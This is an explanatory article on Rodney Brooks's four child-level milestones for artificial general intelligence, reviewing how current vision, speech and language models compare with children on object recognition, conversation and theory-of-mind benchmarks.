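# Rodney Brooks's child-level milestones for artificial general intelligence

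## What did Brooks propose, and why measure AI against children?

Rodney Brooks is an emeritus professor of robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directed the artificial intelligence laboratory. He has also founded several robot companies, among them iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In July 2018 he published a four-part essay on his blog about how researchers might get to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the general competence of a human being. The last part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, sets the field four goals, each an ability that children ordinarily have by a certain age:

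- object recognition at the level of a two-year-old
- language understanding at the level of a four-year-old
- manual dexterity at the level of a six-year-old
- social understanding at the level of an eight-year-old

Brooks believed that no system could count as generally intelligent without reaching these four milestones, which he called "goals" or sometimes "pseudo goals". He also thought that a system that reached all four would still have most of the way to go to general intelligence.

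### Two imagined workers

Brooks called what an AGI must be able to do "a murky question". To make the question concrete, he picked two jobs and invented a worker for each in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*. He meant the milestones to serve these two workers.

The eldercare worker (ECW) is a robot that looks after an aging man, Rodney, in his own home for ten or twenty years. It has to tell relatives from delivery people and from strangers who should not come in. It also has to understand Rodney when he starts to forget nouns, get him in and out of bed, and eventually help him in the bathroom. Brooks also gave it a dilemma in which it notices that Rodney has had an accident in the night, and Rodney asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. A robot as intelligent as a person would have to weigh his privacy against his health and explain afterwards how it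 did so.

The services logistics planner, or SLP, does not need a body. Its sample assignment is to design a dialysis ward for an existing hospital, including the layout, the machines, the staffing, the emergency routes, and what happens to patients who miss their slot because of travel problems. SLP has to know enough about people to realize, without being told, that relatives in the waiting room will get bored and want snacks. Brooks stipulated that this is the first dialysis ward anyone has designed, so that SLP cannot learn from thousands of earlier ones.

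These are adult jobs, but much of their difficulty lies in skills people learn before they are ten, such as knowing what the old man is pointing at or that a visitor has not yet heard the bad news.

### Earlier versions of the list

Brooks had held some of his 2018 goals since at least 2005. Spinney's profile of him that year in the magazine The Scientist, *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, gave two of them as his career goals, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. Brooks told her that robots had become pretty good at navigation over twenty years, but that none of them manipulated the environment or really understood the objects they encountered outside the lab. The list therefore seems to have begun as a roboticist's account of what his own machines could not do.

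Brooks published all four milestones in June 2008 in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that was part of a special report, *The Singularity*. He introduced them as capabilities "any true AGI would have to possess", and gave a reason that is missing from his 2018 post: they might have been the foundation from which higher levels of human intelligence evolved. He guessed that a machine with all four capabilities might take 10 years or 100, and strongly suspected that AI with recognizably human cognition would not arrive before 2030. Later that year he showed the same list in the slides for a talk, *Robotics*, under the words "But, Also Need Research". He kept the same ages in 2018, although deep learning (the training of large neural networks on many examples) had by then transformed speech and image recognition.

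### Competence, performance and the refusal of tests

Brooks wanted to measure competence, and he thought most people were measuring performance. Performance is success at a particular task, and competence is the general ability that an observer infers from it. Brooks (2017) had drawn this distinction in an essay on seven mistakes people make when they predict the future of AI. People constantly judge one another's general abilities from single performances, and it usually works. For example, a tourist who gets clear, confident directions from a stranger will go on to ask the same stranger how to pay on the bus. The mistake is to extend this habit to machines. Brooks gave the example of software that correctly labels a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that could also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat it, but the labeling software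 of 2017 could only label more photos. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, so the example is dated, but it still illustrates the distinction.

Brooks discussed exams as a special case of the same problem in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*. In 1961, a program by Jim Slagle did better than MIT undergraduates on a freshman calculus exam, but this led to little progress toward general intelligence. Examiners assume, without having to think about it, that a person who passes also knows many things the exam doesn't test. They can infer far less about a program from the same marks. Brooks was "supremely confident" that AI would need more than fifty years to meet the requirements for an MIT degree.

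So he declined to turn the milestones into tests. He cited the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, as a warning. As Brooks reads Alan Turing's 1950 paper, Turing used the game to discuss objections to thinking machines and did not mean it as a benchmark. The press treated it as one anyway. Tournaments followed, serious researchers largely ignored them, and eventually "pretty dumb chat bots" won. Brooks disliked research competitions because he thought they bred groupthink and led people to put a lot of effort into gaming the rules. He worried that just stating a specific goal could start a competition, which may be why he hedged his own goals with the word "pseudo".

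Brooks proposed using judges rather than a test. They would be generally informed people who had spent a long time with both the AI system and children of the right age. He gave them no formal definition to apply, just as most people have none for art or pornography. For ECW and SLP, he was content to let the market pick the best versions.

The obvious objection is that nobody can score a goal that has no test. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer writes that when people ask AGI researchers how they will know they have succeeded, the researchers have to answer that they don't yet know. He proposed a benchmark, and the seven properties he wanted from it included low cost and simplicity. Having a panel of informed judges get to know a system over a long period is neither cheap nor simple.

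In Part II, Brooks conceded that some readers would be disappointed to find no simple metric for ECW and SLP, and replied that no single multiple-choice test earns anyone a PhD either. He expected people to learn how good the systems were by challenging them continuously and evaluating them over many years. This is a fair point about how people recognize expertise, but a doctoral candidate does at some stage face named examiners who reach a verdict. Brooks named no examiners, set no threshold, and gave no procedure for cases where two well-informed people disagree. He also called the milestones "unambiguous levels of competence", which is hard to reconcile with leaving them undefined. Brooks had complained in 2017 that nobody can ever refute a claim about a sufficiently magical future technology, and much the same complaint applies to a skeptic who can always ask for a little more competence.

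The comparison with children makes the goals somewhat more specific, since most parents have a good idea of what a four-year-old can manage in conversation. But anyone comparing today's AI with the milestones has to rely on benchmarks and demonstrations, which show performance, and argue case by case about how much competence each one is evidence of.

### What Brooks claimed, and what he dated

In his 2018 essay, Brooks presented the four milestones as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. He called them "crucial" and wrote that without them intelligent systems would never seem natural or as intelligent as people. He also wrote that reaching all four would be "just a small part of the way" to human-level intelligence. In Part II he guessed that at least a hundred things were still missing, each comparable to the control of flight, which the Wright brothers solved and other inventors had not.

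Brooks did not require machines to reach the milestones the way children do. People often told him that airplanes fly without imitating birds, and he accepted the argument up to a point. But he added that no airplane can take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree, and that people will not let AI systems into their lives if the systems are too foreign to relate to.

Brooks set no dates for the milestones, but he did date some related abilities in a separate list of predictions, which he published on 1 January 2018 and reviewed in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In that list, NET followed by a year means "no earlier than" that year, and BY means that the event will happen by the given year. NIML means "not in my lifetime", which Brooks counts as not before 2050, a year that begins days after his 95th birthday. A NET prediction is wrong only if the event happens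 early, so it remains correct even if the event never happens, while a BY prediction is wrong if the year passes without the event.

| Ability | Brooks's date, January 2018 |
|---|---|
| A conversational agent that carries long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns | Lab demonstration NET 2023, deployed systems 2025 |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with multiple tasks | NET 2028 |
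| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of humans as a six-year-old understands them | NIML |

The robot in the second row is an early form of ECW. Eighteen months before that prediction's date, Brooks declared it safe because, he said, nobody had solidly demonstrated even one of the tasks. If an eight-year-old understands people at least as well as a six-year-old does, the last row implies that Brooks did not expect a robot to reach the social milestone before 2050.

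Someone still has to judge whether even these dated predictions have come true. Brooks has added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he predicted but that he thinks differ from what everyone had promised. His example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely on people who can intervene remotely. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves Brooks to decide what counts as fulfilling his own predictions.

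### Are the milestones necessary?

AI reached research-level mathematics before any robot had the dexterity of a six-year-old. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939, in July 2026. But in August, Scientific American reported that the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. In September, according to Scientific American, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed.

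Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons: dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

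Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the machine, but Alpöge describes guiding the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, still expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

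This does not directly refute Brooks. His claim that AGI needs the milestones leaves open whether mathematics needs them too, and he would presumably class even a very hard proof as a performance. Formal proof also suits a machine unusually well. In Part III, Brooks argued that reading a book takes common sense because authors skip whatever a human reader can fill in, and he remarked that ordinary mathematical proofs skip steps too. A fully checked Lean proof includes every step. But his fifty-year forecast for the MIT degree now looks badly wrong, at least for the mathematics courses.

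The results do more to weaken the 2008 argument that a child's abilities are the foundation for higher ones. Human intelligence may well have evolved that way, but a machine has now helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis without being able to tie a shoelace, so machines don't have to acquire these abilities in the same order as humans.

Whether the milestones are necessary for AGI depends a good deal on what AGI means. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score it on ten cognitive abilities, including mathematics, memory, and visual and auditory processing, but not on physical skill. Their definition therefore does not require a six-year-old's dexterity, though the other three milestones are still relevant. Brooks, by contrast, described AGI research in 2017 as the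 attempt to build "autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world", and said that this had always been his motivation. In 2008 he expected the AGIs of the future to be robots.

His position in 2018 was less clear-cut than that. He presented SLP as an instance of AGI and said that it need not have a body. He wrote that robots' poor manipulation skills, particularly with floppy things such as fabric, were "alright for SLP but a big problem for ECW". If so, at least one of his two general intelligences could do without the dexterity milestone. He might answer that SLP has to understand what hands can do in order to lay out a ward for nurses and cleaners, but that would require only knowledge about dexterity, not dexterity itself. Perhaps he thought all four milestones were necessary for an AGI that does the whole range of human work, and fewer for one that runs only in the cloud.

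An older observation, Moravec's paradox, underlies the dispute. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in the 1980s that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is a recent addition that feels harder only because people are not very good at it. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he concluded that computing might soon automate most informational work and still leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport to people.

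Brooks reasons similarly when he writes that evolution has built perhaps a hundred perceptual tricks into people, who use them without noticing. This is the best argument for measuring AI against children, because it explains why exams for adults would miss so much of what is difficult. But the argument is only about difficulty, and a machine may be able to do without an ability that is ancient and very hard to engineer.

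## Can AI recognise objects as a two-year-old does?

Brooks's milestone for object recognition covers a good deal more than naming the thing in a photograph. He described four abilities that a two-year-old already has:

- color constancy, which means seeing an object's color as stable when the light on it changes
- recognizing a new member of a familiar class, such as a chair with oddly shaped legs or a toy chair made for a doll
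- judging what an object could be used for, such as whether a rock would do as a seat
- one-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a single example

Brooks tested the second ability during a public talk. He showed a two-year-old girl from the audience one of his own keys, which she had never seen, and asked her what it was. She looked puzzled and told him, with a little scorn, that it was a key. Brooks illustrates one-shot learning with giraffes. A child who sees one drawing, photo, stuffed toy or film of a giraffe, or a live one for a few seconds, will recognize giraffes in all of these forms for life.

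Researchers have studied the recognition of familiar classes far more than the other three, and machines have also made the clearest progress on it.

### Children against neural networks

Neural networks name objects in ordinary photographs about as well as adults do, so psychologists make the pictures harder to recognise. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 146 children and teenagers aged 4 to 15, along with nine adults. A picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, visual noise replaced it, and the child pointed to one of 16 icons, which included a chair, a knife and an elephant. Some children saw pictures with up to 35% of the pixels turned black or white, and others saw pictures with their local structure scrambled.

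The two networks trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labeled photographs, were 15 to 30 percent less robust than the four- to six-year-olds. Three other networks, trained on 14 million, 940 million and 3.6 billion images, reached human levels and sometimes passed them, so by 2023 children no longer led the largest networks in accuracy on distorted pictures.

The children had needed much less practice, though. Huber and colleagues estimated how many pictures a person sees by counting every eye fixation as a new one, which is generous. By that count, a 13-to-15-year-old has seen about 779 million. The network trained on 3.6 billion images recognized about as many of the more distorted pictures as these teenagers did (roughly 65%), but it had processed 7.2 billion pictures, counting repeats. The estimate is rough, and the result depends on the counting method. If a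 child sees one new picture every waking second, and repeats don't count for the machine, the network trained on 14 million images was about as efficient as a six- or seven-year-old.

A second comparison used younger children and sparser pictures. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, showed object outlines to 128 children aged three to five for 100 to 300 milliseconds. Some outlines were complete, some had disturbed contours, and some had pieces missing. The children chose between two answers. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in every condition, even at 100 milliseconds. Three-year-olds did so with complete outlines, but with disturbed or incomplete ones only at some of the longer exposures.

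To give the networks their best chance, Ayzenberg and Lourenco tried six ways of reading out an answer and kept the best. Even so, the networks mostly matched only the youngest children, at the fastest speeds or with the most damaged outlines. Science Advances published the journal version in July 2025. According to Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg now works, the only models to beat the children had more visual experience than a human could ever have.

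In both studies, then, children outperformed networks with modest training and lost to some with enormous training. Neither study tested two-year-olds, and Brooks never asked for recognition in a tenth of a second or through heavy static. A two-year-old might do badly at such tasks. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites evidence that recognition in clutter, noise or unusual lighting doesn't become adult-like until at least the age of ten. Gaps in knowledge also lower children's scores. The youngest group in the 2023 study recognized only 36% of the undistorted clocks, against 97% for adults, presumably because many didn't yet know clocks well.

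### Strange chairs, toys and sketches

Brooks probably exaggerated when he claimed that a child can identify a chair that has "no visual features in common" with any chair the child has seen before. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* describes one theory of vision, in which people store objects as simple arrangements of solid parts. Under this theory, a kitchen chair and an overstuffed armchair have the same core structure, a seat and a back. If the theory is right, a machine could recognize unusual chairs by attending to overall shape and ignoring material and decoration.

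When Huber and colleagues showed children images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, even the youngest group went by shape in about 88% of their decisions. Older networks have typically done so only 20 to 40% of the time, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025).

The best networks have since come much closer to toddlers. The 2025 study *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?* tested a large set of existing models on "caricatures", objects reduced to a few simple solid shapes. Each model had to match a realistic picture with the caricature of the same kind of object. Several models reached the estimated level of a 24-month-old. The toddlers' level came from earlier experiments, so the study did not test children and models side by side, but it is one of the few comparisons at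 the age Brooks chose.

The same study found a weakness in how the models handle the arrangement of parts. It used animal silhouettes whose upper halves an earlier team had flipped, so that the head sat over the wrong legs. This change makes the animals harder for adults to recognise, but it had little effect on most of the models. They may have recognised a rabbit by its ears regardless of where the ears were. This could matter for chairs, since a seat and a back make a chair only if they are in the right places. But children start to use the arrangement of parts at around 20 months and take years to master it, so a two-year-old might not do very well either.

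Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a benchmark that gives toddlers and machines the same task. A child hears a word and picks the matching picture from a small set of photos, silhouettes, blurred images, simple solids or small patches of detail. Toddlers did about as well with silhouettes as with photos. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but their results depended heavily on the type of picture.

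These results suggest that a good current model should have little trouble recognising an unfamiliar key or a doll's chair. The 2025 comparison included CLIP, from 2021, and DINOv2, from 2023, and several of the models tested already coped with toy-like shapes.

### Colors and usable rocks

There is much less evidence about color constancy. Brooks predicted that systems would not acquire it from looking at images online, because evolution had built special mechanisms for it, and he advised researchers to build it in. The comparisons with children can't show whether he was right, because Huber and colleagues showed their distorted pictures in gray and Ayzenberg and Lourenco used outlines. *Learning Through Little Eyes* (Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen, 2025) includes color in a benchmark for models that learn from video filmed from an infant's viewpoint, but it tests whether they can tell colors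 apart, which a system can do without color constancy. A proper test could include a white cup in shadow and a gray cup in sunlight that send the same light to the camera. The system would have to call the cup in shadow white and the cup in sunlight gray.

Psychologists call the uses that an object offers its affordances. The child studies are of little help here too, because they test whether children know what a thing is, never what someone could do with it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can easily write that people sit on rocks, but it could have learned that from text alone. Brooks's two-year-old looks at a particular rock and judges whether it is low and flat enough for her to sit on. To test a model fairly, one would have to show it several rocks, only some of them suitable, and compare its choices with those of people who had tried to sit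 on them.

### One giraffe, remembered for good

The giraffe example is hard to turn into a test for a machine because any model trained on the internet has seen thousands of giraffes. The tester needs an animal or object that cannot have been in the model's training data, and then has to decide which of two abilities to measure.

One ability is recognising a new kind of object while the example is still in view. A user can give a model a picture of an invented animal, name it, and ask which of ten other pictures shows the same kind of animal, and the model can compare the pictures directly. *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?* included a simple version of this test without names. A model saw a novel shape and had to match it to the same shape in a new texture rather than a new shape in the old texture. After a correction for the difficulty of the shapes, the strongest networks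 did about as well as three-year-olds had in an earlier experiment. This is decent evidence that models can match objects, but the test did not include matching a drawing to a stuffed toy or a live animal.

The other ability, the one Brooks described, is to keep the new category. A conversation does not normally change a model's weights, the numbers that store its training. The invented animal is therefore lost when the conversation ends, unless the developer retrains the model or the software saves the picture and supplies it again later. Brooks allowed methods that differ from human ones, so a saved picture could count. But the software would have to supply it whenever it was relevant, including months later when the user shows the system a plush version without mentioning the earlier conversation.

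Children also probably need somewhat more to learn from than Brooks said. The developmental psychologist Linda Smith looked for the moments at mealtimes when small children hear the names of things. As AIhub (2024) reported from her talk, she concluded that a single episode is enough for a child to know for life what a pizza is. But in such an episode the pizza stays in view and someone names it a handful of times. The child sees it from many angles, perhaps with bites missing, which provides much more information than a single photograph. This supports learning from one encounter but doesn't show that one still picture would be enough.

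### BabyVision

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the best-known recent comparison of vision-language models with children, measures none of these four abilities. Its 388 questions, of 22 types, are based on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. They include mazes, tangled lines, spotting the odd one out, counting stacked blocks and imagining folded paper, and they leave out pictures that require much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

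Children took a much shorter test of 20 questions in one 45-minute class period. The group had 20 children each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Only Gemini consistently did better, and it was still about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn what they see into words, which describe exact curves and solid shapes poorly. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three colored trash bins. Gemini described in detail how it followed each line, but it switched lines at a crossing and so swapped the bins for two of the items. The models did even worse at counting stacked blocks, some of which were hidden. No model got more than 20.5% right, while the adults got them all right.

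By June 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had scored 68.5% on the full test, according to LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard. That closed about two fifths of the gap between Gemini's score and the adults' in roughly half a year. The leaderboard covers only four models, none of them from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the best score by the end of 2026 is probably higher. It is unclear whether Kimi has overtaken the six-year-olds, because they took only the short test.

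BabyVision provides little evidence about Brooks's milestone. Its tasks include mazes and paper folding, which Brooks did not ask for and few two-year-olds could do. A model could fail at both and still recognise every chair in a furniture catalogue. The results are perhaps most relevant to judging whether a rock can serve as a seat, because that requires a sense of three-dimensional shape, which was one of the models' weaknesses.

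*Easy for Children, Hard for AI* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested similar skills with a benchmark called ChildBench, on which five-year-olds scored 96%. The paper's headline AI score of 52.01% came from the best small model (7 billion parameters) after extra tuning, so it does not show how well the largest models can do.

### How children learn from so little

The kind of views children get of objects may partly explain how they learn to recognise them. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of what her one-year-old son saw and heard, and found that his idea of a duck rested mainly on three objects: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck candy dispenser. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, found the same pattern in head-camera pictures from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. Across 87 mealtimes and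 eight kinds of object, such as cups, spoons and chairs, a single item accounted on average for 48% of an infant's views of its kind, and the top three for 78%.

An infant's cup looks different from above, on its side or half hidden in the sink. An infant's training set therefore contains many images of a few objects, in clusters of similar views with links between them. Ramirez and colleagues built small artificial training sets with this structure, and models that learned from these sets could generalize to new objects after limited training.

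Lu and colleagues copied a different feature of infancy, poor eyesight. They trained networks on pictures that started out blurred, faint and short of color and grew clearer on a schedule taken from human development. Trained on 1.5 million images, one version made 90% of its decisions by shape, which is within the human range, compared with 34% for the same network with ordinary training. Increasing the contrast gradually helped much more than the blur did. The training also reduced accuracy in naming objects, by about four points in a more balanced version that made 83% of its decisions by shape.

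Small models that learn from a child's point of view can also compete with much larger ones on some tasks. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a compact model from scratch on video and speech recorded around infants. It beat GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024, on some of ten tasks adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of measures for young children.

Brooks did not insist on human methods, so a system could meet most of the milestone even if it needed billions of pictures to learn about colors, chairs and seats. One-shot learning is the exception, because it requires learning a new category from very few examples. The limit applies only to examples of that category. A two-year-old who sees her first giraffe has already spent two years looking at dogs, cows and picture books, so a machine may fairly draw on billions of earlier pictures when it learns about an animal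 it has never seen.

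## Can AI converse like a four-year-old and understand people like an eight-year-old?

Brooks described his language milestone mainly in terms of speech. He noted that most four-year-olds can't read or write, but they take turns in conversation and know when they are interrupting or being interrupted. They pick up meaning from tone of voice, faces and where a speaker is looking. In a group of three or four people, they can tell that a remark is for them without hearing their name. They can follow one voice in a noisy room, cope with strong accents they have never heard, and notice when someone they know sounds different from usual.

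He also listed abilities that have little to do with sound. Four-year-olds can follow hypotheticals and nonsense talk, understand incomplete sentences, handle many subtleties of tense, and keep track of a conversation over many minutes. They also know when they are lying.

### What text models already do

Chatbots clearly have most of this second group of abilities, at least in writing. Anyone can check this by asking one what would happen if cats ran the post office, leaving the next sentence unfinished, and returning to the original question half an hour later.

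*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered vocabulary, sentence understanding, math, visual patterns, mental rotation and theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. In the vocabulary and sentence tasks, the child or model matches a word or sentence with one of four pictures.

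The models did relatively well on math and both language tasks. On mental rotation, which requires telling a rotated shape from its mirror image, they all scored roughly at chance. This fits the BabyVision results, in which models struggled with spatial puzzles. The weakness matters little for conversation, but the good language scores don't show whether the models have reached the milestone, because they received the words as text instead of having to understand speech.

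### Taking turns

A full-duplex speech model listens and speaks at the same time, so it can interrupt and be interrupted. Researchers often test such models with Full-Duplex-Bench. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), its first version tests whether the model keeps quiet when the user merely pauses, starts talking when the user finishes, responds when interrupted, and makes small listening noises such as "mm-hm" without taking over.

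*D2* (2026) reports results for the model Qwen3-Omni-D2. When the user finished speaking, the model took its turn 99.2% of the time, after about half a second, and it responded to 99.5% of interruptions. But when the user paused in mid-sentence, it waited only 21.3% of the time. Another model, BayLing-Duplex, waited in 72.2% of the pauses but took more than five seconds to reply to a user who had finished. Speed or patience alone is easy to achieve, but combining them requires telling a pause from the end of a turn. Four-year-olds also interrupt a good deal, and Brooks asked only that they know when they are interrupting, which these scores don't measure.

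*TurnBench* (2026) compared how well 14 systems detect interruptions and the ends of speakers' turns. The best was a specialized system that predicts who will speak next but can't hold a conversation. It caught 84.5% of the turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds, and 94.5% of the interruptions, with a delay of almost a second.

### Joining a group

Group conversation is harder because most of the talk is not for the assistant. In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 scenes with the help of an AI model and turned them into synthetic speech. In each scene, three or four people talk in the presence of an assistant called Aria. One of them asks Aria for something, but otherwise they mostly talk to one another, to other devices or to themselves. Each scene has one version in which the speaker names Aria and another in which only the context shows that the request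 is for Aria.

The best of the eight speech models, MiniCPM-o 4.5, began to respond within five seconds to about 95% of the requests that named Aria and 94% of those that didn't. It stayed silent in about 93% of the cases where it should have. This is good evidence that it can often tell who someone is talking to, which is close to what Brooks asked for. But fewer than half of its answers were correct, and when a person answered the question while the model was still talking, it stopped only 56% of the time.

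The other models did worse. PersonaPlex stayed silent in only 4% of the moments that called for silence. FLM-Audio spoke after 1,901 of the requests that named Aria but gave only two correct answers. All eight models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the results may understate what the leading companies' own voice products can do.

Ma and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro written transcripts with the speakers labeled. It responded to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria but only 30.4% of those that didn't. A strong text model with a full transcript therefore won't necessarily detect that a remark is meant for it. The lower rate may simply reflect caution, since an assistant that interrupts is more annoying than one that must be addressed by name. The benchmark also leaves out the speaker's gaze, which a child in the room could use as a cue.

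### Long-term context

The scenes in *Duplex-MPE* last only about 100 seconds on average, yet MiniCPM-o's accuracy on requests that named Aria fell from 49% for early requests to 43% for late ones. Brooks says a four-year-old can keep track of context over many minutes of talk.

In 2018, Brooks predicted that a conversational agent with long-term context and no easily recognizable patterns would appear in deployed systems in 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeated his assessment from two years earlier that "one half" of this had happened. People could talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not fall into recognizable patterns, but it remembered nothing beyond the text of the current conversation. In January 2026 he added that he had been "too optimistic". He thought language models would still need some form of episodic memory (a record of particular past events)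 and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

Brooks's verdict on his own prediction seems too harsh. OpenAI began to give ChatGPT a memory that lasts between conversations in February 2024, a few weeks after his first comment, and in 2025 extended it to draw on a user's past chats. As of late 2026, companies also sell personal agents that keep working for a user from day to day. Most of these products rely on saved notes or old conversations and leave the model's weights unchanged, but Brooks did not mention weights in his 2018 prediction, so the memory half, as originally worded, came true roughly on time.

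If anything, Brooks may have been too generous about the other half. People who read a lot of chatbot prose soon learn to recognize its patterns.

In his 2026 comment, Brooks also asked for more than he had in his prediction. He wanted a coherent agent that talks as though it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". Saved notes can record that a user's mother was ill in March, but they don't ensure that the agent will judge well whether to ask about her in April. That judgment is closer to the social milestone.

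### The toy elephant

By age eight, Brooks wrote, children can put their own beliefs, desires and intentions into words, and they understand that other people's may differ. His main example was the false-belief task, which goes as follows:

1. A person sees that Box A contains a toy elephant and that Box B is empty.
2. The person leaves the room.
3. While the child watches, the experimenter moves the elephant to Box B.
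4. The experimenter asks the child where the elephant is, and the child says Box B.
5. The experimenter asks where the person will look for the elephant after coming back.

A child who understands false beliefs says Box A, because the person did not see the move. A younger child tends to say Box B, where the child knows the elephant is.

The task is easy for an eight-year-old. Psychologists at first agreed that children could pass it from about the age of four, and some later argued from eye movements that even 15-month-olds understand something similar. Brooks's milestone includes much more, such as inferring people's wants from their actions, knowing what needs no explanation, and helping a stranger by saying "over there".

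Language models began to pass written versions of the task several years ago. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorized them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman, also a psychologist, changed such tasks slightly to remove the false belief. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate, seemingly because it had learned how such stories usually end.

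van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared 11 models with 73 children aged 7 to 10. Besides the basic task, they used a harder version about what one character thinks another character believes. Sally thinks that Anne has gone to buy ice cream at the fountain, unaware that the ice-cream man has told Anne he is moving to the swings. GPT-4 did better than the children overall, and nearly perfectly on stories about white lies, sarcasm and bluffing. But when the researchers wrote completely new stories for the harder version, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both fell well below the children.

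The comparison favored the models elsewhere, because the seven- and eight-year-olds earned only 45% of the available points on the basic task. Van Duijn and colleagues thought the children scored low partly because they had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them, which could lower a child's score even if the child understood Sally.

### Does the model keep track of beliefs?

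According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the leading models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to the format can still cause them to make mistakes.

The same book describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers to detect beliefs from the internal activity of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. The researchers found separate traces of what the character believed and what the all-knowing reader believed. When they shifted the activity in the directions the classifiers had found, the models' performance changed, even on kinds of task the classifiers had not been trained on. This is hard to explain if the models only match familiar story endings, and it suggests that they represent other people's beliefs, though perhaps not reliably.

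*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can work out what a person believes and also use that to predict and judge what the person does. The researchers wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked the models whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the can or report the mold, and, once she has paid, whether paying was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question. A later version of the paper also tests GPT-5, from August 2025.

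| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that Mary did not know about the mold, but it often predicted that she would report the mold anyway. It did worse than chance on the last question, so it was not just guessing. Its answers tended to assume that Mary knew what the reader knows, which is much the same mistake a small child makes when she says Box B.

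When Gu and colleagues included the model's own answer about Mary's knowledge in the next question as a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behavior and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o also improved, but only to 42.2% on judgment.

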